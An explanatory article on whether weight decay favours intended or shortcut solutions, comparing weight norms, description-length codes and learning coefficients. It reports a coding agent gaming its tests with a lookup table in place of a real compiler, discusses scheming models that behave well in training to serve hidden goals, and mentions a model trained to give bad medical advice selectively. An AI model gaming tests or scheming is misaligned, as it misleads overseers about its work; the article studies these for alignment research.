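# Does Regularisation Favour Intended or Shortcut Solutions? Comparing Their Weight Norms

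## What are intended and shortcut solutions, and where does regularisation come in?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, and many different settings usually work. An intended solution is a trained network that fits the training data by the rule its designers wanted, while a shortcut solution fits the same data by a cue or trick that fails outside training. Regularisation changes training to favour simpler solutions, even if they fit the data less well. Weight decay, a very common kind, shrinks all the weights a little at each step and so penalises large ones. If one solution can fit the data with smaller weights overall, weight decay should tip training towards it. Which solution that is depends on the case, and researchers have found examples of both.

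If nearly every cow in a training set of photographs stands on grass, a classifier can label the photographs correctly from either the animal or the background. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that seem to recognise cows well until a cow stands somewhere unusual, such as a beach.

Language models that write programs are a second example. When automated tests set the score, a model can solve the task or game the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a suite of visible tests and a hidden suite that combined the same features in realistic use. On the task of writing a C compiler, one agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and produced a program that only looks up its input in that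 table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program that ran the agent kept whatever scored best on the visible suite.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. But the two compilers are programs, and the agent's weights never changed. The example would match the classifier if a model were trained on its test scores. The intended solution would then be a setting of the weights that makes the model write real compilers, and the shortcut solution would be a setting that makes it write lookup tables.

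### Why the training data leave the choice open

The training loss, L(w), is the network's average error on the training examples, where w is the list of all its weights. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, an error measure that is small when the network gives high probability to the correct label. To train the network, gradient descent works out how L changes with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats. L does not depend on how the network arrives at its answer, so a network that outputs "cow" with 99% confidence because of the legs has the same loss as one that does so because of the grass.

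An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that fits every training example. Large networks have a great many of these, including some that capture no rule at all. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training set perfectly or almost perfectly, while their accuracy on new pictures stayed at 10%, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples, each made up of d numbers. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, at the image size they used, that is a little over 100,000 weights, and their networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million.

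With that much capacity, a network can learn the animal rule, the background rule, or a mixture, and still fit the data. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this with a toy dataset in which each training image contained a star or a moon. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could label these images correctly by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions. People would have gone by shape, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that no network could infer that preference from the training images.

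Testing on held-out images from the same source cannot separate the rules, because those images contain the same coincidence. That takes images that break the coincidence. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on such held-out data. It reports cases from medical imaging, language processing and other fields in which these models behaved very differently in use.

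Inductive bias is whatever leads training to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. Architecture alone can rule out a solution. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut. Regularisation usually enters through the loss or the optimiser.

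### The penalty on weights

Textbook weight decay adds a term to the training loss, so that training minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Here ‖w‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ is a small positive number that the designer picks. With step size η, one step of gradient descent on this sum replaces w by (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss. The factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks every weight by the same small fraction, hence the word "decay", and the −η∇L(w) term improves the fit.

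Now let w_A be a solution that reads the animal and w_B one that reads the background, and suppose that L(w_A) = L(w_B). Subtract one penalised loss from the other. The two training losses cancel, and what remains is

(λ/2)(‖w_A‖² − ‖w_B‖²).

So when the training losses are equal, the solution with the smaller norm has the lower total for any λ above zero. If the norms are 10 and 12 and λ is 0.001, the penalties are 0.050 and 0.072, so the totals differ by 0.022. When the losses are unequal, the background solution still has the lower total as long as its extra training loss, L(w_B) − L(w_A), is less than the difference in penalties. With a large λ, a solution with a smaller norm can therefore have the lower total even if it fits the training data worse.

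The two norms need to be compared at equal loss because a classifier that already gets every label right can usually lower its cross-entropy further just by scaling up its weights, which makes it more confident. Without equal loss, a difference in norm may only reflect which network trained for longer. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, compare mechanisms inside a network by how much norm each needs for a given strength of output. They call the mechanism that needs less norm more efficient and argue that weight decay favours it in the end. A less efficient mechanism can still appear first if training finds it faster.

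*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reserves "regularisation" for methods that give up some fit in exchange for simplicity, and uses "inductive bias" for a preference among solutions that all fit perfectly. Weight decay can act in both ways, because a strong penalty sacrifices fit while a vanishingly weak one only selects among solutions that fit equally well. For linear classifiers, as the penalty strength λ shrinks towards zero, the direction of the penalised solution approaches that of the minimum-norm separator, the smallest weight vector that classifies every training point correctly by a fixed margin. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses this result.

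### The preference that remains without a penalty

Setting λ to zero removes the explicit regularisation, but gradient descent may still favour some solutions over others. The clearest case is linear regression with more weights than examples, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the data. Zhang and colleagues start from w = 0. Each step adds a multiple of a training example to w, so the final w is a weighted sum of training examples. If the examples are linearly independent, exactly one such sum fits all the labels. Every other perfect fit equals this one plus a component at right angles to all the examples, which makes the vector longer without changing any training prediction. Gradient descent therefore finds the solution with the smallest norm, even with no penalty in the loss.

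Classification needs a different argument, because the weights never stop growing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for a linear classifier on separable data, the direction of w converges to that of the minimum-norm separator. Convergence is extremely slow. After t steps the remaining distance shrinks only about as fast as 1/log t, so the direction is still changing long after the training error has reached zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the two results as counterparts, each singling out one solution among infinitely many with no training error.

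The evidence for deep networks is looser. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reports that, without explicit regularisation, test error kept falling as networks grew past the size needed to fit all the training data, even though most of such a network's possible perfect fits would generalise terribly. It conjectures that optimisation tends towards solutions of low complexity, where the measure of complexity is "perhaps norm", but it does not settle which measure is right.

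An experiment that switches weight decay on and off therefore compares stronger regularisation with weaker regularisation, and may not include any training without regularisation. The difference in accuracy can be small. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an Inception-type network trained on randomly cropped images reached 89.05% accuracy with weight decay and 89.31% without it. The older AlexNet design reached 81.22% with weight decay and 79.66% without it. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the network could have switched between rules that fit those images equally well without a change in test accuracy.

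A small norm is also not in itself a sign of a good solution, and no mathematical result so far guarantees that the solution with the smaller norm is the intended one. Zhang and colleagues fitted minimum-norm solutions to handwritten digits, first on the raw pixels and then after a standard image transformation. The transformation raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. Classical learning theory ties good generalisation to the limited flexibility of a whole class of models, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties it to the low norm of an individual model. They add that the size of a norm depends on how one chooses to write the model down.

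The formula also covers only one kind of weight decay. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, rescales the step for each weight separately and applies the decay outside that rescaling. Treny Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with an added shortcut signal that agreed with the label 95% of the time. The signal had the same total strength whether it occupied 4 input values or 196. The two versions were equivalent for ordinary gradient descent with the squared penalty, which gave the same results on both. At equal training loss, AdamW was 29.9 percentage points more accurate than that baseline when the concentrated signal was reversed at test time, but 22.9 points less accurate when the spread-out signal was reversed. The likely reason is that AdamW's decay acts roughly as a cap on the largest individual weight,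 whereas the formula penalises the sum of squares. This is one small task, but it shows that the claim "weight decay favours the smaller norm" must specify which norm.

### Exact ties and exceptions

In the star and moon images, shape and location are perfectly correlated, so the shortcut and the intended rule give the same label on every training example. The labels therefore provide no reason to prefer either rule, and which one the model learns depends entirely on its inductive bias.

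Ordinary data contain exceptions, such as cows on beaches, which are training examples on which a given feature points to the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues study them in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network that uses only the background misclassifies a waterbird on land. To fit every example, it has to memorise that picture, using details peculiar to it to change the answer there and nowhere else. The shortcut solution then consists of the background rule plus the memorised exceptions, and both add to its norm.

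The intended feature can have exceptions too. A bird may be blurred or half hidden while the lake behind it is clear, and a network that uses only the bird must memorise those pictures. Sagawa and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the intended feature has so many exceptions that the shortcut, which has few, has the smaller norm. Varma and colleagues describe the opposite outcome when a general rule is compared with pure memorisation. Each new example increases the norm needed for memorising but not for the rule, so with enough data the rule has the smaller norm.

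The compiler case is further from a tie than the other two. The lookup table beat the genuine compiler by 44 percentage points on the visible tests, so a system selecting on that score would favour the table before any weight penalty applied. A tie was possible in principle, since Zhao and colleagues supply a reference program for each task that passes both suites, but the agent had not found such a program.

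The same comparison applies to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Suppose a language model could earn the same training score through aligned behaviour or through misaligned behaviour, such as gaming its tests or scheming (behaving well in training to serve a hidden goal). Regularisation favours whichever behaviour needs the smaller weight norm, so strengthening it helps if that is the aligned behaviour and makes matters worse if it is the misaligned one. Finding out which it is requires obtaining both solutions at the same training loss and measuring their weight norms.

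## How is the cost of a solution measured, in weight norm and in bits?

Computing the norm of a trained network is easy, but finding the cost of a behaviour is harder. Many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, some with far more norm than they need, and the cost is the smallest norm of any weights that produce it. For a single function f, *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) calls the squared version the representation cost:

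R(f) = the minimum of ‖w‖² over all weights w with which the network computes f.

Minimising the training loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖² over weights is then equivalent to minimising the training loss plus (λ/2)R(f) over functions. So if training reaches the optimum, weight decay penalises each function f by (λ/2)R(f).

The definition must specify the set of inputs on which the network has to compute f. If that set contains only the training photographs, an animal classifier and a background classifier that give identical outputs on them are the same function and have the same cost. They count as different functions only if the set includes pictures on which their outputs differ, such as a cow on a beach. Many functions fit the description of a behaviour like "goes by the animal", and the behaviour's cost is the lowest cost among them.

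A trained network gives only an upper bound on the smallest possible norm of a solution. If training produces an animal classifier with norm 10, the minimum is at most 10, but it could be 7. Finding an intended solution at 10 and a shortcut solution at 12 does not settle which has the smaller minimum norm, because a better search might find a shortcut at 9. In practice, norms do vary between training runs. Varma and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113 from many random starting points, and the norm needed for a given output strength varied considerably, even among networks that used the same general algorithm. It varied much more among networks that had memorised random labels. Repeating the training and keeping the smallest norm tightens the bound, but only a proof or an exact calculation can show that nothing smaller exists. For linear classifiers, standard optimisation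 software finds the minimum-norm separator exactly, which is one reason theorists favour them.

Papers also differ in which weights they count. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026), for example, leaves out the biases, the constants that a network adds to each unit's input.

### Equal loss, equal margin or equal output strength

Scaling up a classifier's weights makes it more confident, so a comparison of weight norms has to correct for this. The size of the correction depends on the network's depth. In a κ-layer ReLU network without biases (a ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise), multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ.

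Suppose an intended solution has norm 10 and a margin of 5, meaning that the correct label's score exceeds the next highest by at least 5 on every training example. A shortcut solution has norm 12 and a margin of 10. In a two-layer network, doubling the intended solution's margin to match the shortcut's requires multiplying every weight by √2, which raises its norm to 14.1, above the shortcut's 12. In a ten-layer network with the same starting norms and margins, the factor is only 1.07, so the intended solution's norm rises to 10.7 and stays below the shortcut's.

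Comparing solutions at equal loss differs from comparing them at equal margin, because the loss is an average over examples and the margin depends on the worst one. A shortcut solution that has barely memorised its exceptions can match the intended solution's average loss with a much smaller margin. Margin is the right condition for theorems about minimum-norm separators, which describe training with a vanishing penalty. For a run with a finite penalty, loss is the better choice, because training trades it off against the norm. Varma and colleagues instead matched networks by the score they gave to the correct answer. They trained networks with various amounts of weight decay, sorted them into six groups by that score, and compared norms within each group.

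### Large weights that change nothing

The simplest network with a misleading norm is a single ReLU unit with input weight u and output weight v, which computes v·max(0, ux). *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) points out that multiplying u by any positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For example, an input weight of 10 with an output weight of 0.1 gives the same outputs as weights of 1 and 1, but its squared norm is about fifty times larger (100 + 0.01 = 100.01, compared with 1 + 1 = 2).

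Given time, weight decay removes the imbalance. After rescaling by s, the squared norm is s²u² + v²/s², which reaches its minimum of 2|uv| when the two terms are equal. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same condition for a unit with many inputs, where the norm of the incoming weights equals the size of the outgoing weight at the minimum. A network trained briefly, or without weight decay, may be far from this balance. Rebalancing every unit before measuring the norm corrects this. It never changes a prediction or raises the norm, so it tightens the upper bound, although a quite different arrangement of weights may have a still smaller norm.

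Normalisation layers further complicate the use of weight norm as a measure of cost. Batch normalisation takes each unit's input across a batch of examples, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If the weights that produce this input grow tenfold, the division cancels the factor of ten. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that the squared penalty on such weights has no regularising effect, and that the same is true for layer normalisation, a related method common in language models. Shrinking these weights almost to zero leaves the function unchanged, so they add nothing to the representation cost R(f) for any behaviour.

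Even when normalisation stops the scale of a layer's weights from affecting the output, their norm still affects training. A gradient step turns a short weight vector further than a long one, and *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) estimates that such a layer's effective learning rate is roughly η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal step size. In its experiments without weight decay, growing weights cut the effective rate by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data. The change in effective learning rate explained nearly all of weight decay's benefit to generalisation. If an intended and a shortcut solution in a batch-normalised image classifier have different total norms, the gap may therefore only reflect how each one trained. A fairer comparison counts only the layers whose scale still affects the output, usually including the last layer.

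### Distance from the starting weights

Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that already has weights w₀. If the change is δ, the new squared norm is

‖w₀ + δ‖² = ‖w₀‖² + 2w₀·δ + ‖δ‖².

Changing the weights from w₀ by δ gives a squared norm of ‖w₀‖² + 2w₀·δ + ‖δ‖². Suppose w₀ has norm 100 and two behaviours each need a change of length 1. The first term is then 10,000 and the last is 1 for both behaviours, but the middle term can be anything from −200 to 200, depending on whether the change points towards zero or away from it. A comparison of total norms would therefore mostly reflect the direction of the change. The distance ‖δ‖ measures only its size, so the cost of a behaviour is defined as the shortest distance from w₀ at which the model shows it. This cost depends on the starting model as well as the behaviour, because a model that nearly behaves that way already needs only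 a small change.

But not every regulariser penalises this distance. Ordinary weight decay on all the weights pulls them towards zero, so it still penalises the total norm, accidents included. A penalty on ‖w − w₀‖² pulls them back towards their starting values, w₀. Weight decay on an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original model stays fixed, is close to the second case. LoRA, a common type of adapter, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and weight decay on A and B shrinks this change without affecting w₀. The rescaling problem also applies here, since 10A and B/10 have the same product as A and B, so a comparison of two LoRA adapters must either balance the two factors first or measure BA itself.

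### What a gap in norm is worth in bits

A gap of 20 in squared norm could be large or negligible. One way to give it a unit is to treat weight decay as a prior, a statement of how plausible each weight vector is before training. Under a Gaussian prior of width σ, every weight follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the density at w is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/(2σ²)). If two solutions differ by Δ in squared norm, the smaller one has a density exp(Δ/(2σ²)) times higher. One bit corresponds to a factor of two, so the gap is worth

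Δ/(2σ² ln 2) bits.

Δ = 20 corresponds to 14 bits at σ = 1 and 1,443 bits at σ = 0.1. For a fine-tuned model, the prior can be centred on w₀ instead of zero, and Δ is then the gap in squared distance from w₀.

The penalty strength λ determines the relevant σ. Cross-entropy, summed over n training examples, is the length of a code for their labels, measured in nats (1 nat is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits). Multiplying the penalised loss, L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², by n gives nL(w) + (nλ/2)‖w‖², and matching the second term to the prior gives σ² = 1/(nλ). For two solutions with norms of 10 and 12, λ = 0.001 and 50,000 examples, σ is 0.14 and the gap of 44 in squared norm amounts to about 1,590 bits. That is only about 0.03 bits per example, so the higher-norm solution can make up the difference by predicting the training labels slightly better. The match with a Gaussian holds for the textbook penalty, but Musat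 (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that it fails for decoupled weight decay, the kind used in AdamW.

The formula gives a ratio of densities, which is not yet a code length. A density is a probability per unit of volume, and any exact weight vector has probability zero, so sending one exactly would take infinitely many bits. The number of bits in a real message depends on how precisely the receiver must know the weights, and two solutions with the same norm can require very different precision.

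Hinton and van Camp solved this problem in 1993 by coding noisy weights. The sender and receiver agree on the prior. Instead of the exact trained value μ of a weight, the sender draws a random value from a narrow bell curve of width s around μ and sends that. Writing the value down finely takes many bits, but the sender had to use random bits to make the draw, and those bits can carry some other message. The receiver recovers them after working out which curve the sender drew from. Subtracting this refund leaves a finite cost, however fine the grid, and for this reason the method is known as the bits-back argument. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies it to neural classifiers. For Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the net cost of one weight is

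ln(σ/s) + (μ² + s²)/(2σ²) − 1/2 nats.

Summed over all weights, the μ² terms give ‖μ‖²/(2σ²), the same quantity as before. If two solutions tolerate the same noise, everything else cancels, and their code lengths differ by exactly Δ/(2σ² ln 2) bits. If they do not, the first term can easily dominate. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, σ = 1, and one solution still works with noise of width 0.1 while the other works only with noise of width up to 0.01. The second solution needs 3.3 more bits per weight, or about 3,300 bits in all. A squared norm smaller by 20 would shorten its code by only 14 bits.

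The result still depends on the choice of prior, as the jump from 14 to 1,443 bits showed. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops such codes for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It also allows the prior to have adjustable parameters, another idea from Hinton and van Camp.

Musat proves a theorem connecting norm and bits without any prior over weights. It covers looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly and can therefore run any program, with weights restricted to whole multiples of a fixed step. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. As K grows, the smallest squared norm of a network computing the function, with weights measured in steps, approaches K/log₂ K, because each non-zero weight holds only a few bits in its value but about log₂ K more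 in its position in the network. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need a squared norm of around 50,000 if the formula were accurate at that size.

This is the best theoretical reason to expect simpler solutions to have smaller norms, but it is hard to apply to a particular pair of solutions. No general procedure computes K. The theorem covers only the weights with the smallest possible norm and does not address whether training finds them. Because it holds only in the limit, when two functions have nearly equal program lengths, the one with the shorter program may have the larger minimum norm.

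### Prequential coding

Prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding measures a solution's cost in bits without describing its weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a conversation between Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a network and the same training procedure. Both have the training inputs, but only Alice has the labels.

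Alice sends the first batch of labels using a code based on the untrained network's predictions. A label to which the network gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one at 50% takes 1 bit and one at 25% takes 2. Bob decodes the batch, and both train their copies of the network on it in the same way. Alice then sends the second batch using the updated network's predictions, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. Bob ends up with the trained network too, without Alice sending any weights. The total number of bits sent is the prequential description length.

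The following made-up example has 400 yes-or-no labels in four batches. One learner can use only the intended feature, which is hard to extract but very reliable. The other can use only a shortcut, which is easy to extract but has exceptions.

| Batch of 100 labels | Intended: bits per label | Intended: running total | Shortcut: bits per label | Shortcut: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
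| 2 | 0.50 | 150 | 0.30 | 130 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 175 | 0.20 | 150 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 185 | 0.20 | 170 |

The shortcut gives the shorter code, at 170 bits against 185 for the intended solution. Suppose that after the last batch the intended learner would need 0.05 bits for each new label and the shortcut learner would still need 0.20. At those rates, 400 labels would take 20 and 80 bits respectively. Subtracting these from the code lengths leaves 165 bits for the intended solution and 90 for the shortcut. These are the extra bits needed because each learner had to learn, which Donoway and colleagues call the excess description length.

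In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat the remainder as the description length of the solution itself and examine the effect of dataset size. For N labels, the totals in the example are 165 + 0.05N for the intended solution and 90 + 0.20N for the shortcut, which are equal at N = 500. With fewer labels the shortcut has the shorter total description, and with more labels the intended solution does.

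They tested this prediction on pictures of handwritten digits that a network had to sort into those below and above 5, with the digit's colour as a shortcut. To measure how many bits each solution took, they trained networks on data in which they had shuffled every feature but one. To save computation, they retrained from scratch only at a series of growing dataset sizes and used each network to encode the whole next block of labels. They then trained ordinary networks on the unshuffled data and recorded the dataset size at which the networks changed which feature they mainly relied on. Predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all their configurations. In a second set-up, small watermarks indicated which source a picture came from and so helped to predict its label, but using them required learning many arbitrary patterns. More data did harm in this set-up, because networks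 relied on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes but switched to the watermarks once there was enough data for the better predictions to save more bits than learning the watermarks took.

Prequential codes are also short in practice. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used one to compress the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits to 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of their original length. A noisy-weight code was six times as long. Both lengths are upper bounds, and the comparison suggests that the noisy-weight one was loose.

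However, prequential coding has two drawbacks for studying weight decay. It rewards solutions that a network learns from few examples, but weight decay penalises large final weights, and a solution that takes many examples to learn could still have a small norm. It also leaves out most of the weight change that memorising requires. Donoway and colleagues show that random labels give an excess description length near zero, because learning them does not help predict the next ones. Yet a network must change its weights to memorise them. Similarly, memorising the exceptions to a shortcut changes the weights without helping to predict the next exceptions.

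### How much room a solution has

The noisy-weight code gave shorter descriptions to solutions that tolerate more noise. Two other measures are based directly on this tolerance. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution that raise the loss by at most ε. If there are two weights and the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc of area πε. If the excess loss is w₁² alone, so that w₂ has no effect, they form a strip of width 2√ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls in proportion to ε in the first case and to √ε in the second.

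The local learning coefficient, k, is the exponent in this relation, 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. It is d/2 when the loss rises quadratically in every direction in the space of d weights, and redundancy among the weights lowers it. Specifying the weights closely enough to keep the loss within ε of its minimum takes about k·log₂(1/ε) bits. At ε = 1/256, that is 8 bits for the disc and 4 for the strip. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that, under idealised assumptions, there is a code for n samples that is about k·log₂ n bits longer than a code built on the true distribution. If two solutions' coefficients differ by 10, their excess code lengths differ by about 133 bits at n = 10,000.

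The local learning coefficient does not have the rescaling problem. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling ReLU units can make a solution look arbitrarily sharp without changing its function, which undermined most earlier measures of flatness. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proves that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, including this rescaling. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks whose hidden units square their input. In these networks, a unit with d input weights and p output weights typically contributes (d + p − 1)/2 to the coefficient. The 1 is subtracted because rescaling moves the weights along one direction without changing the function. On modular addition, Cullen and colleagues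 associate memorising solutions with higher coefficients than general ones. At equal loss, a lower coefficient means more posterior probability in a Bayesian comparison, but they stress that it does not determine when a network moves from one solution to the other during training.

Exact formulas for the coefficient exist for few networks, and nobody knows its true value for a large transformer, so researchers usually estimate it. They take noisy gradient steps around the solution, with a weak pull back towards it, and record the average rise in loss. The estimate depends on the noise level, the strength of the pull and the sampling method. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested estimators on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where the true value is known. Samplers that adapt the step size to each weight did best.

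Urdshals and colleagues therefore used compression as an independent check. They rounded each weight in Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points in training, to one of a limited set of levels. For each model they found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed more levels, and the relation was nearly linear over a long stretch of training (R² = 0.98). However, their theory predicts a linear relation with the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, and they fitted the number of levels itself. The result is therefore good evidence that the estimates rank models correctly, but weaker evidence for the formula.

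Local volume reflects the size of the region as well as the rate at which it shrinks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures how far a trained network's weights can move in random directions before its predictions change by more than a small set amount. It uses these distances to estimate the probability that weights drawn from the Gaussian used to initialise the network would land in the region. The negative logarithm of this probability is a description length. It also depends on the weight norm, because the Gaussian gives less probability to regions far from zero.

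For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated volume was one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 for each weight, which is more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. Either the estimated volume is too small or the initial Gaussian makes a poor code for trained weights. Underestimation is probably at least part of the reason, because random sampling tends to miss the rare directions that account for most of the volume.

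The estimates may still rank networks correctly. Scherlis and Belrose compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on the training images and badly on a separate set. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, and so the longer description, even when they measured it on images not used in the poisoning. For much of the first 30,000 steps, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the poisoning had held back learning in general and a network that has learned less has a larger volume. Comparing volumes, like comparing norms, therefore requires networks that fit the data equally well.

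### When norm and description length disagree

Weight norm and length in bits can rank two solutions differently even when their losses are equal. For example, a single ReLU unit computes 2·max(0, x) with input weight 1 and output weight 2, or with both weights equal to √2. The squared norms are 5 and 4, so weight decay favours the second pair. A code that writes weights as fractions favours the first pair, because 1 and 2 are short to write and √2 can't be written exactly as a fraction.

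Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, use a code of this kind, which gives the weight 0.1 (1/10) a shorter description than the smaller weight 0.02234 (1,117/50,000). They started with small recurrent networks that solve language tasks perfectly, used a search program to mutate the weights, and compared the networks it selected under different penalties. One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets. The perfect network took 113 bits to describe, and encoding the training strings with it took another 1,544 bits. Under the squared-norm penalty, the search replaced this network with one that took 408 bits to describe and saved only 7 bits on the training strings. The new network's test loss was 1.2% above the optimum. When the search minimised total description length instead, the selected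 network still took 113 bits.

The two networks do not fit the training strings equally well, so this is not a clean comparison of norms. A search with no weight penalty also drifted, to a network of 355 bits, which suggests that the training strings caused the drift and that the norm penalty failed to prevent it. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) had reported a similar result for another simple formal language, where the correct network was an optimum of total description length but not of the training loss with a squared-norm penalty.

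## How can two competing solutions be built for the same training data?

Ordinary training usually produces the same one of the two solutions, even when repeated from new random weights. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, made training images out of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. Each block predicted the label. They trained 32 networks from different starting weights, repeated this five times, and found that every network used the handwritten digit and ignored the other three blocks. To compare weight norms, researchers therefore have to construct the missing solution deliberately, and their method can affect the norm they measure.

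### Changing the data or the loss

The most direct method is to randomise one feature, so that only the other predicts the label. Teney and colleagues did this to find out how well their architecture could use each of the four blocks in their images. For each block, they trained a new network on images with the other three blocks filled at random. On test images where only the chosen block was informative, the networks scored 99.7% for digits, 89.7% for house numbers, 77.4% for clothing and 68.7% for objects. In the cow example, pasting each animal onto a random background would produce the intended solution, and pasting random animals onto the usual backgrounds would produce the shortcut.

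This works only if the designer can edit one feature without changing the other, which is easy with pasted blocks and much harder with features such as a language model's reasons for an answer. The resulting networks also haven't been trained on the original data. A network trained on random backgrounds has to handle every combination of animal and background, which may take more norm than classifying the original photographs by animal. A background network trained on random animals has the opposite problem, because its norm doesn't include the extra norm needed to memorise the exceptions in the original data. Finishing the training on the original data corrects both problems, provided that the network still uses its assigned rule afterwards.

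A milder change is to keep the original data and add examples on which the rules disagree, such as cows on beaches. But a large network can memorise a few added examples and still use the shortcut for everything else. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed all the exceptions from the Waterbirds photographs, so that the background predicted the label perfectly, and then put some back. Even with 128 restored, ordinary training did worse on the hardest group of test pictures than their own method, described below, did with four labels.

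The added examples must also contradict the shortcut. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) drew a small box on 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images, at a position that depended on the label. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without boxes. It learned to classify such images fairly well but still mostly followed the box when there was one, because doing so had caused no errors on the new images.

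When two behaviours agree on the training domain and differ elsewhere, the designer can add a penalty on behaviour outside the domain. In fine-tuning, the new loss is

L(w) + β·D(w),

where D(w) is the average divergence between the answers of the fine-tuned model and those of the original model on questions from other domains. The divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. Researchers have used such a penalty to train a language model that gives bad medical advice but behaves normally on other subjects. The penalty has no direct effect on questions left out of D. If β is small, it may only weaken the unwanted behaviour until tests no longer detect it. If β is large, the model has to match the original very closely on a great many questions, and this may itself take extra norm.

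### Training networks to disagree

With the methods above, the designer has to know both rules in advance. Disagreement training needs only a first solution and some way of asking for a different one. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one network normally and then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled examples. With two classes, if the networks give probabilities p and q to the same class, each unlabelled example adds a multiple of

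−ln(p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

to the second network's loss. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the networks would give different answers if each picked its answer at random with its own probabilities. When both are 99% sure of the same class the term is 3.9, and when they are 99% sure of opposite classes it is 0.02.

Suppose that colour and shape each take two values and always match in the training data, and that the first network classifies by colour. When the colour and shape of an unlabelled example point to different classes, the second network can disagree with the first only by choosing the class that matches the shape. The second network should therefore learn to classify by shape, and Pagliardini and colleagues prove that it does in an idealised version of this case. They also tested the method on coloured handwritten digits, where each digit had its own colour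 in training and a random one at test time. Ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy, and the better of the two disagreeing networks reached 90.2%.

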